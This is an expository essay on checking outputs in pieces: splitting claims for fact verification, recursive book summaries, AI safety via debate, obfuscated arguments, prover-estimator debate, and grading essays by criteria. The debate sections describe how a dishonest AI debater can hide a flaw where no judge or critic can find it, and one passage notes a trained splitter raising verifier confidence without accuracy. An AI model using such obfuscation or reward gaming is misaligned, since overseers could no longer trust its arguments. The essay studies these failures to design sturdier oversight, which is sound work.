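Factored decomposition was about four percentage points less accurate than chain of thought, though still more accurate than answering with no reasoning. The model repeatedly wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without the original question. Radhakrishnan and colleagues dealt with such failures by adding better examples to the prompt. A planted mistake also changes the answer more often with factored decomposition. This makes the reasoning worth checking, but it also means that a wrong subanswer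 is more likely to make the final answer wrong if no check catches it.

### One sentence, three scores

A claim cut out of a paragraph, like a subquestion, needs enough context to make sense. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) shows why this matters with a sentence from a biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino: "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." The sentence is false because Tarantino was born in 1963.

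| How the sentence is split | Claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split it as it stands | He was a director (true). He worked in 1930s cinema (false). He was highly influential in directing (true). | 2 of 3 |
| Split it, then add context to each claim | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director (false). He worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director (false). He was highly influential in directing in the 1930s (false). | 0 of 3 |
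| Add context to the sentence, then split it | Tarantino is an American filmmaker (true). He was an influential director (true). He worked in 1930s cinema (false). He was highly influential in directing (true). | 3 of 4 |

In the first version, a checker who sees only "He was a director" can't tell who "he" is. If she has another person's page open, she might reject a true claim or accept a false one. Adding context to each claim fixes this but repeats the error about the 1930s in all of them, so one mistake counts three times and hides the parts that were right. Adding context before splitting creates a true claim that isn't in the sentence, and if the splitter repeats that claim for other sentences of the biography, the score goes up each time.

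Wanner and colleagues' remedy is to give the verifier both the short claim it must judge and a fuller version that explains what the claim refers to. The fuller version serves as a stated premise, of the kind that helped with written proofs. They compared different ways of splitting the text, adding context and running the check on a fixed set of biographies written by twelve language models. The average share of supported claims ranged from 33% to 62% depending on the method, even though the biographies stayed the same. A result such as "62% of the claims are supported" therefore means little without a description of the splitting, though the comparison doesn't show which score is closest to the truth.

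### When splitting does more harm than good

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, looked at cases where a model judged a text correctly as a whole and incorrectly after splitting. They found four kinds of fault:

- The splitter drops something, such as a key detail or the "because" that connects two facts.
- It leaves a claim vague, for example by referring to "this event" or "the research".
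- It cuts too finely and produces claims that repeat each other or state the obvious.
- It changes the meaning or adds something the text didn't say.

The first fault is the most serious for a checker, because a false statement that the splitter drops never reaches a judge. The faults also trade off against each other. FActScore, a widely used splitting method designed to produce the smallest possible facts, tended to cut too finely, while VeriScore, which keeps only verifiable claims, tended to leave things out.

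Hu and colleagues then measured the effect on the final verdict. The figures are *balanced accuracy*, the average of the success rates on supported and unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

| Texts | Verifier | Not split | Split by FActScore | Split by VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8% | 56.9% | 52.2% |
| Wikipedia sentences | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 71.1% | 74.7% |
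| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 56.3% | 59.0% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 57.9% | 67.3% |

Splitting the Wikipedia sentences with FActScore helped the weak verifier a little but made the strong one nine points worse. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and generally doesn't help strong ones. This fits George and Stuhlmüller's result that ChatGPT gained ten points and GPT-4 less than one. The last row is a partial exception, since the strongest verifier gained two points from VeriScore's cautious splitting.

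They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let A be the verifier's accuracy on a text of given complexity. Without splitting, the verdict is right with probability A(whole) × (1 − r), where r is the chance that the search for evidence goes wrong. With splitting, it is right with probability A(part) × (1 − E), where E covers errors in splitting and in all the extra searches. The parts are simpler, so A(part) is higher than A(whole), but E is higher than r.

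Suppose r is 3% and E is 12%. Splitting raises the overall accuracy of a weak verifier that gets 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts right from 58% to 70%. A strong verifier that gets 90% of whole texts and 94% of parts right falls from 87% to 83%, because the parts are only slightly easier for it and E is just as large.

Under the model, splitting should help more on longer texts. Hu and colleagues tested this by attaching each Wikipedia sentence to the sentences before it. With the strong verifier, splitting had been harmful, but it now helped by up to one point. This is weak support, since all the scores were close to guessing. The longer texts kept the labels of the original sentences even though nobody had checked whether the added sentences were supported, which may explain the low scores. The results were clearer in a test with texts of one to nine sentences. Splitting the longer texts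 into more claims helped at first and then hurt, and the best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences.

The assembly rule also matters. Hu and colleagues combined the claims' scores with the harmonic mean, a kind of average that low values pull down sharply, because rejecting a text for its single lowest score makes the result too sensitive to one mistake by the verifier. With a pass mark of 0.5, a text with three claims scoring 0.95 and one scoring 0.1 fails, since its harmonic mean is 0.30. If nine claims score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the mean is 0.51 and the text passes. A softer rule keeps false alarms from accumulating in long texts by tolerating an occasional low score, so it can also pass a long text that contains a false claim.

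### Training a model to split

One repair is to have the model check its own split for the four faults and try again. With GPT-4o mini as the verifier, this raised FActScore's result on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% for no splitting. Much of the harm from splitting therefore came from bad splits, which the model could fix by checking them.

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, instead fitted the size of the pieces to the verifier. Verifiers were most confident at different sizes, one with a single fact at a time and another with four together. Their method, *dynamic decomposition*, trains a small model to decide whether to cut a claim in two. The reward is the increase in the verifier's confidence after a cut.

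Lu and colleagues report in their abstract that accuracy rose by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but their detailed results show this gain only for claims written by the search tool Perplexity. On claims written by ChatGPT, the verifier became more confident but no more accurate, and sometimes much less accurate. When these claims contained four facts each, a verifier that could look up evidence was right 84% of the time after FActScore's splitting and 65% after dynamic decomposition. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can learn to raise confidence without improving accuracy, and they attribute this to the verifier's weakness.

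In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained the splitter itself. Their 8-billion-parameter model first learned from splits by a model fifty times larger. Further training rewarded it for correct formatting, for splits that led the verifier close to the right verdict, and for meeting a checklist of requirements, such as that each claim name the people and things it refers to. The last column below shows *macro-F1* averaged over six test settings. Macro-F1 is an accuracy score that gives supported and unsupported texts equal weight.

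| Splitter | Claims per text | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| VeriScore | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| The 8-billion model with a prompt but no training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| A 405-billion model with the same prompt | 8.7 | 71.1 |
| The trained 8-billion model | 8.1 | 71.8 |

Dynamic decomposition hardly split anything in this test, which hurt it most on long answers from Bing Chat. There it passed 94% of the fully supported answers but caught only 8% of the rest. The trained splitter was more even, passing 61% and catching 50%, but that is still not much better than guessing. It also wasn't the best method on either set of complete chatbot answers. When Magomere and colleagues rewarded only the verifier's verdict and left out the checklist, the model learned to split more coarsely and did worse on the ChatGPT answers than it had before any training.

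Their main comparison doesn't test leaving the text whole. On the ChatGPT answers, the trained splitter reached a balanced accuracy of 56.4%, while Hu and colleagues had reported 56.8% for the same verifier in a similar setup without splitting. Training has produced better splits, but there is still little evidence that splitting well works better than not splitting.

For some claims, better splitting is not enough. *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) sorts the claims in a summary into those that a passage in the source can settle directly and those that require putting several facts together. Small detectors check the first kind. For the second, a language model writes out the premises and reasoning, then checks them step by step. This method reached a balanced accuracy of 74.6%, compared with 67.2% when the small detectors checked every claim. MiniCheck, which uses none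 of these steps and gives only a verdict, scored 76.1%.

HalluTree's advantage is that people can see why it rejects a claim. For example, it rejected the claim that SriLankan Airlines flies only Airbus planes, apart from an air-taxi service the airline had closed. The written reasoning shows that the source confirms the closure but doesn't mention the rest of the fleet. An editor can fix that, but if the verdict were only "unsupported", she would have to find the problem first.

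### True claims and missing facts

Even a perfect splitter and a perfect verifier would miss misleading omissions. Suppose six of eight papers on creatine found no effect on cognition, and a summary describes only the two that found one. Each sentence agrees with the abstract of the paper it describes, so every check passes, but the summary misleads readers about the evidence as a whole.

Scores that count only unsupported claims even reward omissions. If a summary has ten claims and each is 95% likely to be supported, the product of the ten probabilities is about 60%. Deleting any five claims raises it to about 77%, and an empty summary would score 100%. When George and Stuhlmüller's models revised their summaries, deleting a doubtful sentence would have counted as a success, and the results don't measure what the revisions left out.

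*FABLES* (2024), a study of summaries of whole books, therefore treats the choice of content separately from whether the claims are true. It also points out that a reader can judge a summary's coherence from the summary alone, but needs the book to judge its accuracy or choice of content. A few pages of the book may be enough to check one claim, but a judge has to know what else the book contains to find an omission.

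This makes book summaries a hard test for factored cognition, and OpenAI tried it early. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes the project as a trial of ways to supervise tasks whose results people can't easily evaluate. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang, Christiano and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarize short sections of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, repeating this until one summary was left. People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at each level, which they could do quickly without having read the whole book.

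The final summaries were generally sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of the books. The method makes omissions hard to catch. A judge of the top summary compares it with the summaries one level down, so she can't tell if a section summary has already dropped an important event. These losses also compound, so if each level keeps an important event 90% of the time, the event survives three levels about 73% of the time.

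A second map, from the input to the output, solved a similar problem for the sorted list. A checker could likewise go through the book section by section and ask whether the summary includes what matters from each. But unlike a sorted list, which has to keep every item, a summary has to leave out nearly all of the book, so the checker has to judge what matters in each section.

A judge who sees only one section often can't make that judgment. Suppose chapter 2 of a detective novel mentions that the gardener is left-handed. Anyone who reads only chapter 2 would agree to leave this out, and only someone who knows that the solution in chapter 30 depends on the murderer being left-handed would object. Giving the judge of chapter 2 a short account of the ending would help, just as a stated premise helps someone checking a proof. But whoever writes that account has to know which facts about the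 ending make earlier details important, and if nobody reads the whole book, the writer has only the summaries to work from.

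## Can a false argument hide its flaw among many sound steps?

Splitting an output among judges still requires checking every piece. *Debate* is a proposal for verifying outputs with far fewer checks. Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and the system that disputes a claim chooses which part of it to examine.

### One path through an argument

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, explain the idea with a dispute about how many primes there are below some limit. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that there are 78,499 primes up to a million (the true number is 78,498). She has to split her total between the lower and upper halves of the range, so she claims 41,538 and 36,961. Her opponent, Bob, objects to the count for the upper half. Alice splits that count in the same way, Bob objects to one of the new halves, and so on. At each split, the judge only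 has to confirm that the two new counts add up to the one they replace. After about twenty rounds, Alice and Bob disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

This is *recursive debate*. In each round, one side breaks the disputed claim into subclaims and the dispute moves to one of them, until the judge settles the last one. If Alice's total is wrong, at least one of her two counts is wrong too, so Bob always has a wrong count to object to. If her total is right and she answers honestly, Bob loses whichever count he challenges. Irving and his coauthors hope that systems trained to win such debates will learn to tell the truth, provided lying is harder than refuting a lie.

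For the method to work, the judge must be able to confirm that the subclaims settle the claim, which here takes only addition, and to judge the last subclaim without the rest of the argument. Either check can fail when the argument is in ordinary language. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people in which both did. Some debaters made several true claims that together suggested something false, so Barnes and Christiano let the opponent dispute the inference instead of a claim. Other debaters used an ambiguous phrase and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask this copy, which doesn't know how the debate went, what it meant.

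Debate can take very little of the judge's time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a computation made of simple logic gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its two inputs. With a million gates, the judge reads about 20 bits to see where Bob is pointing and three more to check that gate.

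But Bob has to find the error first. In the dispute about primes, he needs the right count for each half. A laptop can count the primes up to a million, but no computer can count those up to a 300-digit number one by one. The 2018 results therefore assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops that assumption for the honest side, but in its method Alice writes out the whole argument in steps a person could judge. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a forum post about that work, such an argument may be far too long to write. A model may answer quickly by using shortcuts it learned from an enormous amount of text, and justifying them might take a number of steps comparable to the amount of text.

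With recursion, Alice can expand only the step that Bob disputes instead of writing out her whole argument. Suppose her argument has 1,000 steps, and each stands for 1,000 smaller steps that a person could judge. Writing everything out takes a million steps, while expanding only the disputed step brings the total to 2,000. This saving is useful only if Bob disputes the step that contains the flaw.

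### A flaw that nobody can locate

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody is known to have found.

A calculation can show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. If an odd number n is prime, dividing 2^(n−1) by n leaves a remainder of 1. For n = 91 the remainder is 64, so 91 isn't prime, but the calculation doesn't produce its factors, 7 and 13. A computer can run refined versions of this test on RSA-2048 in moments.

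Barnes and Christiano imagine a debater who nevertheless argues that RSA-2048 is prime, using two subclaims:

- It has no prime factor below X.
- It has no prime factor above X (other than itself).

If both were true, the number would be prime, so at least one is false. Bob knows this from the test, but the rules require him to dispute one. If he could always tell which was false, he could keep narrowing the range until he found a factor, which is the problem nobody can solve, so he has to guess. If he guesses wrong, the debate moves to a range that contains no factor, where everything Alice claims is true. If each guess has an even chance of being right, he will be right ten times in a row about once in a thousand debates, and ten rounds would barely begin to narrow the range.

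Bob argues that the test identified the number as composite, that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma implies the test is never wrong about composite numbers. Alice can reply that one of these steps must be false, though she can't tell which. Bob makes the same objection to her argument, but only his is correct.

Barnes and Christiano call an argument like Alice's an *obfuscated argument*, which is a long argument for a false conclusion whose few flawed steps neither debater can locate. They don't expect this example to fool a judge, because Bob could explain that checking his proof is much easier than factoring the number, so a failure to find a mistake is good evidence for his argument and hardly any for hers. They were more worried by what happened in their debates about physics.

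### Debates about physics

The problems involved icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Barnes and Christiano recruited judges online who could reason well but didn't know much physics. To qualify, a judge had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

Debaters defending a wrong answer could often make an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument existed for every physics question they studied. Even the first few times the argument was split in two, it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it except to check every step.

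The honest arguments were long and fragile too. Two had about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument had been written out. The debaters hardly differed in their confidence about individual steps, with the widest gap between roughly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask. In an argument about icebergs, the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined one particular step, because the debater hadn't considered which Wikipedia passages could support it.

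Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says that a flaw is too unlikely to worry about, and another who says that a flaw is likely enough to justify rejecting the argument. Every step in the honest argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the obfuscated one. If one step in 1,000 is flawed and she checks 20 at random, she finds the flaw 2% of the time. The other 98% of the time, every step she checks is correct, just as it would be in an honest argument.

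Expertise gives the honest debater only limited help. A physicist may know the answer to a problem because she has solved many similar ones and learned which approaches work. But she can't use that experience alone to find the wrong step in an argument that takes a very different approach, and the experience is hard to convey to a judge. Barnes and Christiano believe that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they could defend to that level with steps a layperson can check.

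They give examples of the problem but no error rates, and they hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The debates show that the problem arises naturally when people argue, but not how often it would mislead a judge.

### Believing every sentence but not the book

An author who has checked every sentence of her book may believe each one and still write in the preface that the book must contain mistakes. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, but they can't all be true. Philosophers call this the *preface paradox*.

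The beliefs are consistent if we treat them as matters of degree, because under the union bound, small doubts about many sentences can add up to a large doubt about the whole book.

In the RSA debate, Bob is like a reader who knows that a book contains an error, as its preface admits, but can't identify the faulty sentence. In recursive debate, his knowledge doesn't count unless he can identify the faulty step. But if a judge rejected every long argument because long arguments tend to contain mistakes, no honest long argument could succeed.

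*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes one attempted repair, which lets Bob test whether Alice could know what she claims. He could choose two large primes, multiply them, and ask a fresh copy of Alice which range contains a factor of the result. If she can't answer, she probably had no basis for her claims about RSA-2048 either. This works for factoring because Bob can easily make a new problem whose answer he knows. For some other kinds of problem, doing so is as hard as solving a problem he is given.

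### Letting the critic be unsure

*Prover-estimator debate* allows Bob to be unsure where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, revise a method first published in 2025. Each round goes as follows:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
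3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. That subclaim becomes the current claim.

In the RSA debate, one of the number's two prime factors is smaller than its square root and the other is larger. Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to the square root into ten ranges that seem equally likely to contain the smaller factor, and claims of each range that the factor is not in it. Like the author who believes each sentence of her book but not the whole book, Bob can give each of the ten claims a probability of 90% while giving 0% to all ten being true, because he expects exactly one to fail.

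Alice now has to say where Bob is wrong. Suppose she picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and suppose the judge could immediately check the claim about that range. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1, the difference between 90% and certainty. The tenth time it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gains nothing, and the same is true if she says 90% is too high. To profit, she has to know something about the factor's location that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

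The judge settles only the last round. In earlier rounds, the scoring compares Bob's estimates with each other. If he gave a claim 30% and his probabilities for its subclaims imply 70%, Alice gains in proportion to the difference if she said 30% was too low, and loses the same amount if she said it was too high. Later rounds count for more, so Bob loses more when he finally has to match the truth than he gains by distorting his early estimates.

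Brown-Cohen and his coauthors prove that Bob can find probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth, on average, with a limited amount of extra computing. But that amount includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to keep q small. The proof also shows only that such a strategy exists for Bob. It constructs the strategy by correcting his estimates against the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find it another way.

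### How much can small doubts change?

Bob can also spread his doubt across the steps of a correct argument. Suppose Alice's argument is correct and has 100 necessary steps. Bob can give each step a 99% chance of being true while being certain that exactly one is false, which puts the conclusion at 0%. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on each step, so Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him on any single step.

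To prevent this, the honest Alice needs a *stable* argument, whose conclusion doesn't depend on small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if errors that affect each subclaim with probability at most ε change the conclusion with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

The standard example is the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. Suppose 40 out of 60 did. To remove the majority, at least 10 of those 40 findings must be wrong. Bob can best hide these errors by spreading them evenly, so that each of the 40 findings has a 25% chance of being wrong. He therefore has to misjudge each finding by 25 percentage points to overturn the conclusion completely, which makes ρ equal to 4.

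*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with a majority of 50 papers out of 99, which a single bad paper would overturn.

| What the conclusion needs | Error that can overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A majority, when 40 of 60 studies agree | 25 points on each of the 40 | 4 |
| A majority, when 50 of 99 papers agree | 2 points on each of the 50 | 50 |
| All of 100 steps | 1 point on each step | 100 |

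A conclusion's stability therefore depends on how much evidence supports it beyond what it needs. One changed vote can overturn the narrowest possible majority almost as easily as one false step can invalidate a proof.

The original definition of stability used conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others, and this led to an error in the paper's main theorem. The July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's overall probability instead and covers every way errors in the subclaims could be related. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined the project for the revision, found and fixed the error.

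### What the protocol guarantees

Suppose Alice has a stable argument for a true claim and can answer every subclaim in it correctly. Then honest play guarantees her an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate with d levels of splitting, whatever Bob does. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this minimum is 1/256. That is a weak signal, but training can average it over many debates.

Without stability, Alice may lose even though she is right. But whatever strategy she uses, some Bob with computing power not too far above hers can still keep her from profiting by lying, even if she hides the flaw where neither of them can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that the method has to reject unstable arguments because it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones.

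The protection against lying holds on average over many questions. That is enough for honesty to earn more reward than lying in training, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct.

Most mathematical proofs fail the stability condition, since one bad step can invalidate the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate only the claims that rest on uncertain evidence. That would handle both kinds of claim, but it wouldn't help with arguments like those in the physics debates, which are too informal to check in Lean but need every step to be right.

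### Picking a step at random

In October 2026, Li and colleagues replaced Bob's probabilities with a simpler task. Alice splits her claim and answers every subclaim. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks one of her answers at random, using weights calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from that answer.

If Alice says that 40 of 60 studies support the drug when there is no majority, at least 10 of those 40 answers are false, so a random pick among them finds a false one at least a quarter of the time, even though Bob doesn't know which ones are false. If the debate has three levels and ρ is 4 at each, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64, and about 300 runs catch it 99% of the time. Each run ends with at most one human judgment, whereas checking everything would take 216,000 judgments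 with 60 subclaims per split.

This method improves on prover-estimator debate because its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for either debater no matter what the other does. Like prover-estimator debate, it requires a stable argument.

Li and colleagues also prove that this requirement is hard to avoid. They assume that debaters can put questions to human judgment but can't inspect how it works. Under that assumption, if no two steps involve the same question, any protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to detect a flaw. The count includes questions Bob answers himself by predicting the judge's answer. If all 60 subclaims have to hold at each of three levels, ρ is 60 and the number of questions is again around 216,000, so no rule for choosing which steps to check does much better than checking them all.

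A second debater may be unnecessary when the argument is robust enough. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes methods in which a single system convinces the checker, provided that the result would still hold if a small fraction of the answers were wrong. This condition is close to stability.

### Is decomposition any safer than before?

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the first version of the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In the comments, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it shouldn't substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split a question into parts. The protocol doesn't solve the examples that she and Christiano had described. It was always possible to avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to avoid being fooled while still accepting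 honest arguments of the same shape.

Irving agreed with her, and the post leaves open whether most questions have stable arguments. The later correction doesn't weaken her objection, since long arguments in which every step matters are still unstable under the new definition. Jacob Pfau suggested in the same discussion that the result should matter to people who hadn't realized that the problem could be confined to true claims. This matters in practice because a developer who uses debate to block dangerous plans can tolerate rejecting some good ones, while debate is much less useful for getting a correct answer to a hard question.

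Barnes saw two ways the problem might be manageable. First, debaters may usually be able to find a short and stable argument for what they know. Her own debaters may have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Christiano gave a counterexample to the first possibility, a model that has learned to translate between two languages without seeing any translated text. It might translate a sentence correctly but have no compact argument that the translation is right. Second, a protocol might be able to show whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one, as mathematicians probably would in the proof behind a primality test.

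To decide between these views, we would need to know how often true claims in fields such as medicine, law and engineering have stable arguments, and whether training produces a capable Bob. Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since Barnes and Christiano's had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with the arguments, and to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably, not just whether it beats a baseline. In July 2026 the revised paper still treated the design of practical training experiments as its central empirical question.

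Pfau proposed a test in which the debaters can see a textbook's proof but the judge can't. They argue about whether the book uses a particular theorem to prove another. A dishonest debater can describe a different valid proof, so the honest one has to explain why the book's proof is more natural. It isn't clear what would count as independent evidence for that.

The theory also assumes that Bob knows roughly what Alice knows. Irving acknowledged that this fails if Alice is a much stronger or very different model, since she could then make arguments that Bob can't defend against. It also assumes that the judge's answers are right. If people consistently misjudge some kind of claim, even a perfectly played debate will lead to the wrong conclusion. Irving's example was AI safety research, where people tend to be too optimistic that a new idea will work. Many organizations plan to automate this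 research and supervise it with methods like these.

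## Do essays, designs and strategies resist being checked in pieces?

Proofs and debates consist of steps, and each step either supports the next or doesn't. Essays, chairs and company strategies have no such steps, so people who judge them usually divide the work by criterion, with separate marks for evidence, structure and style, for example.

Dividing an evaluation by criterion usually doesn't reduce how much each judge has to read. A judge who marks only the structure of an essay still has to read all of it, so her check isn't local in the way that comparing two neighbouring entries in a list is. A few criteria allow local checks, such as whether each reference follows the required format. For the others, the main question is whether verdicts on separate criteria add up to a verdict on the whole.

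### Two ways to grade an essay

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, considers university work that has no single right answer, such as essays, field reports, studio designs and performances. Teachers grade it in one of two ways. In *analytic* grading, they judge the work on each criterion from a fixed list and combine the results, usually with a formula. In *holistic* grading, they judge the work as a whole, give it a grade, and then explain the grade by pointing to particular features.

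Universities have moved towards analytic grading since the mid-1990s. It lets students know in advance what counts, and it seems less arbitrary. Sadler argues that analytic and holistic grading would give many works different grades even if teachers made no mistakes.

Part of the trouble is the formula. Suppose a teacher marks two essays out of 10 on four criteria with equal weights.

| Criterion | Essay A | Essay B |
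|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 1 | 6 |
| Evidence | 9 | 6 |
| Structure | 8 | 6 |
| Style | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 6.5 | 6 |

Essay A is well made but answers a different question. It still gets the higher mark because adding scores lets strength on one criterion make up for weakness on another. A *conjunctive* rule prevents this by requiring a minimum on every criterion, like the rule "accept if every part passes", and would fail essay A. A *disjunctive* rule awards a grade to any work that is good enough on one criterion, so a single brilliant feature can earn the top grade. Sadler suspects that experienced teachers switch between such rules without noticing and use different rules for different grades.

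### What the list leaves out

Sadler's other objections concern the criteria themselves, so a better formula wouldn't resolve them. Published lists for essays usually contain between 6 and 12 criteria. Sadler collected more than 50 from such lists and could have found more. Any list of manageable length therefore omits most of what can make an essay good or bad.

Sometimes a teacher discovers only while reading a student's work that the decisive quality isn't on her published list of grading criteria. She can't count it, because by publishing the list she in effect promised students that nothing else would affect their grades. Other qualities may be impossible to list, because experts recognize them from experience but can't describe them.

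Criteria also overlap. A teacher who has marked an essay for coherence may find little left to assess under structure. If she gives a mark for each anyway, she counts the same strength twice.

Sadler's proposed test of whether a list of criteria is complete is that nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that does well on every criterion but isn't good. He reports that teachers meet both kinds. When the formula disagrees with their overall impression, many teachers adjust the marks on the criteria until the total matches that impression. Some start from the total and divide it among the criteria. A completed marking sheet that looks like a set of separate checks may therefore record a single holistic judgment.

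Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. He also admits that holistic grading has serious faults. Teachers tire and drift towards leniency or severity. They mark a mediocre essay differently after a run of excellent ones, and what they know about a student affects the grade. He expects at least some of these faults in marks for single criteria too. He compares the two methods as they would work if applied perfectly, but a university has to choose between them based on how well tired teachers apply them.

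He excludes one large class of work from the argument. If students design a procedure for solving some type of problem, a teacher can measure whether it works, how fast it is, and how well it copes with difficult cases. If nothing else matters, those three measurements fully define its quality. So some designs can be judged one criterion at a time without missing anything. This becomes difficult when people can't say in advance everything they want from a design.

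### Criteria that depend on each other

Marking each criterion separately can also miss how the criteria combine. Suppose a company can price a new coffee machine high or low, and sell it either in a few shops with trained staff or in supermarkets.

| | Few shops, trained staff | Supermarkets |
|---|---|---|
| High price | Works | Fails |
| Low price | Fails | Works |

Scoring the price and the shops separately, then adding the points, cannot rank these four plans correctly. Between them, the two plans that work use a high price, a low price, few shops and supermarkets once each, and so do the two that fail. The two pairs therefore have the same total score, so the working plans can't both score higher than both failing plans.

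The company could add a third criterion, "Does the price suit the shops?", but whoever judges it has to look at both the price and the shops. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations. Sadler points out that typical marking schemes allow for none of these combinations, while a holistic judgment can in principle respond to any. He adds that nobody knows how many a human reader can really take into account.

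### Simple sums against expert judgment

Psychologists have tested how well experts combine separate pieces of information, and the experts have not done well. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a test involving graduate students in the University of Oregon's psychology department. A few years after the students were admitted, the faculty rated 111 of them on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". Dawes then measured how well various methods would have predicted those ratings, using correlation, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one.

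The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A formula that put each student's test score, college grades and college's selectivity on a common scale and added them had a correlation of 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because its rating scale changed from year to year and only 23 students could be compared, but Dawes found the same pattern in other studies.

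| What people predicted | Average judge | Formula imitating the judge | Formula with random weights | Formula with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
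| Value of an ellipse, set by the experimenters | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The second column of figures comes from formulas fitted to each judge's own past judgments. These formulas predicted better than the judges themselves, apparently because a formula, unlike a person, applies the same weights every time. Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, provided that each piece of information counted in the right direction.

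Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, all of whom had died. Expert doctors had recorded several features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival when a statistical formula combined them.

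### How much do interactions matter?

The last row of the table bears on Sadler's point about combinations. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value of ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k stood for its size, its shape and how grey it was. Every term was an interaction, so no feature counted on its own. Yet the sum of the three features had a correlation of 0.97 with the value.

In a made-up example, features of 2, 2 and 2 give a value of 12, while 1, 2 and 3 give 11, and 1, 1 and 4 give 9. Adding the features gives 6 in all three cases, so the sum doesn't reflect these differences. But these differences are small compared with the difference between any of these values and 48, the value for features of 4, 4 and 4.

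Adding works here because more of any feature raises the value, whatever the other features are. Dawes makes this the main condition for his result. The coffee machine doesn't meet it, since a higher price helps in one kind of shop and hurts in the other. So the objection that criteria interact is strong only when the interaction can reverse a feature's effect, so that the same feature improves one work and spoils another.

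Essays seem to have both kinds of criterion. Making an essay's claims more accurate probably never makes it worse. But a joke can improve one paragraph and spoil another, and detail that helps a newcomer can bore a reader who knows the subject.

### A larger comparison

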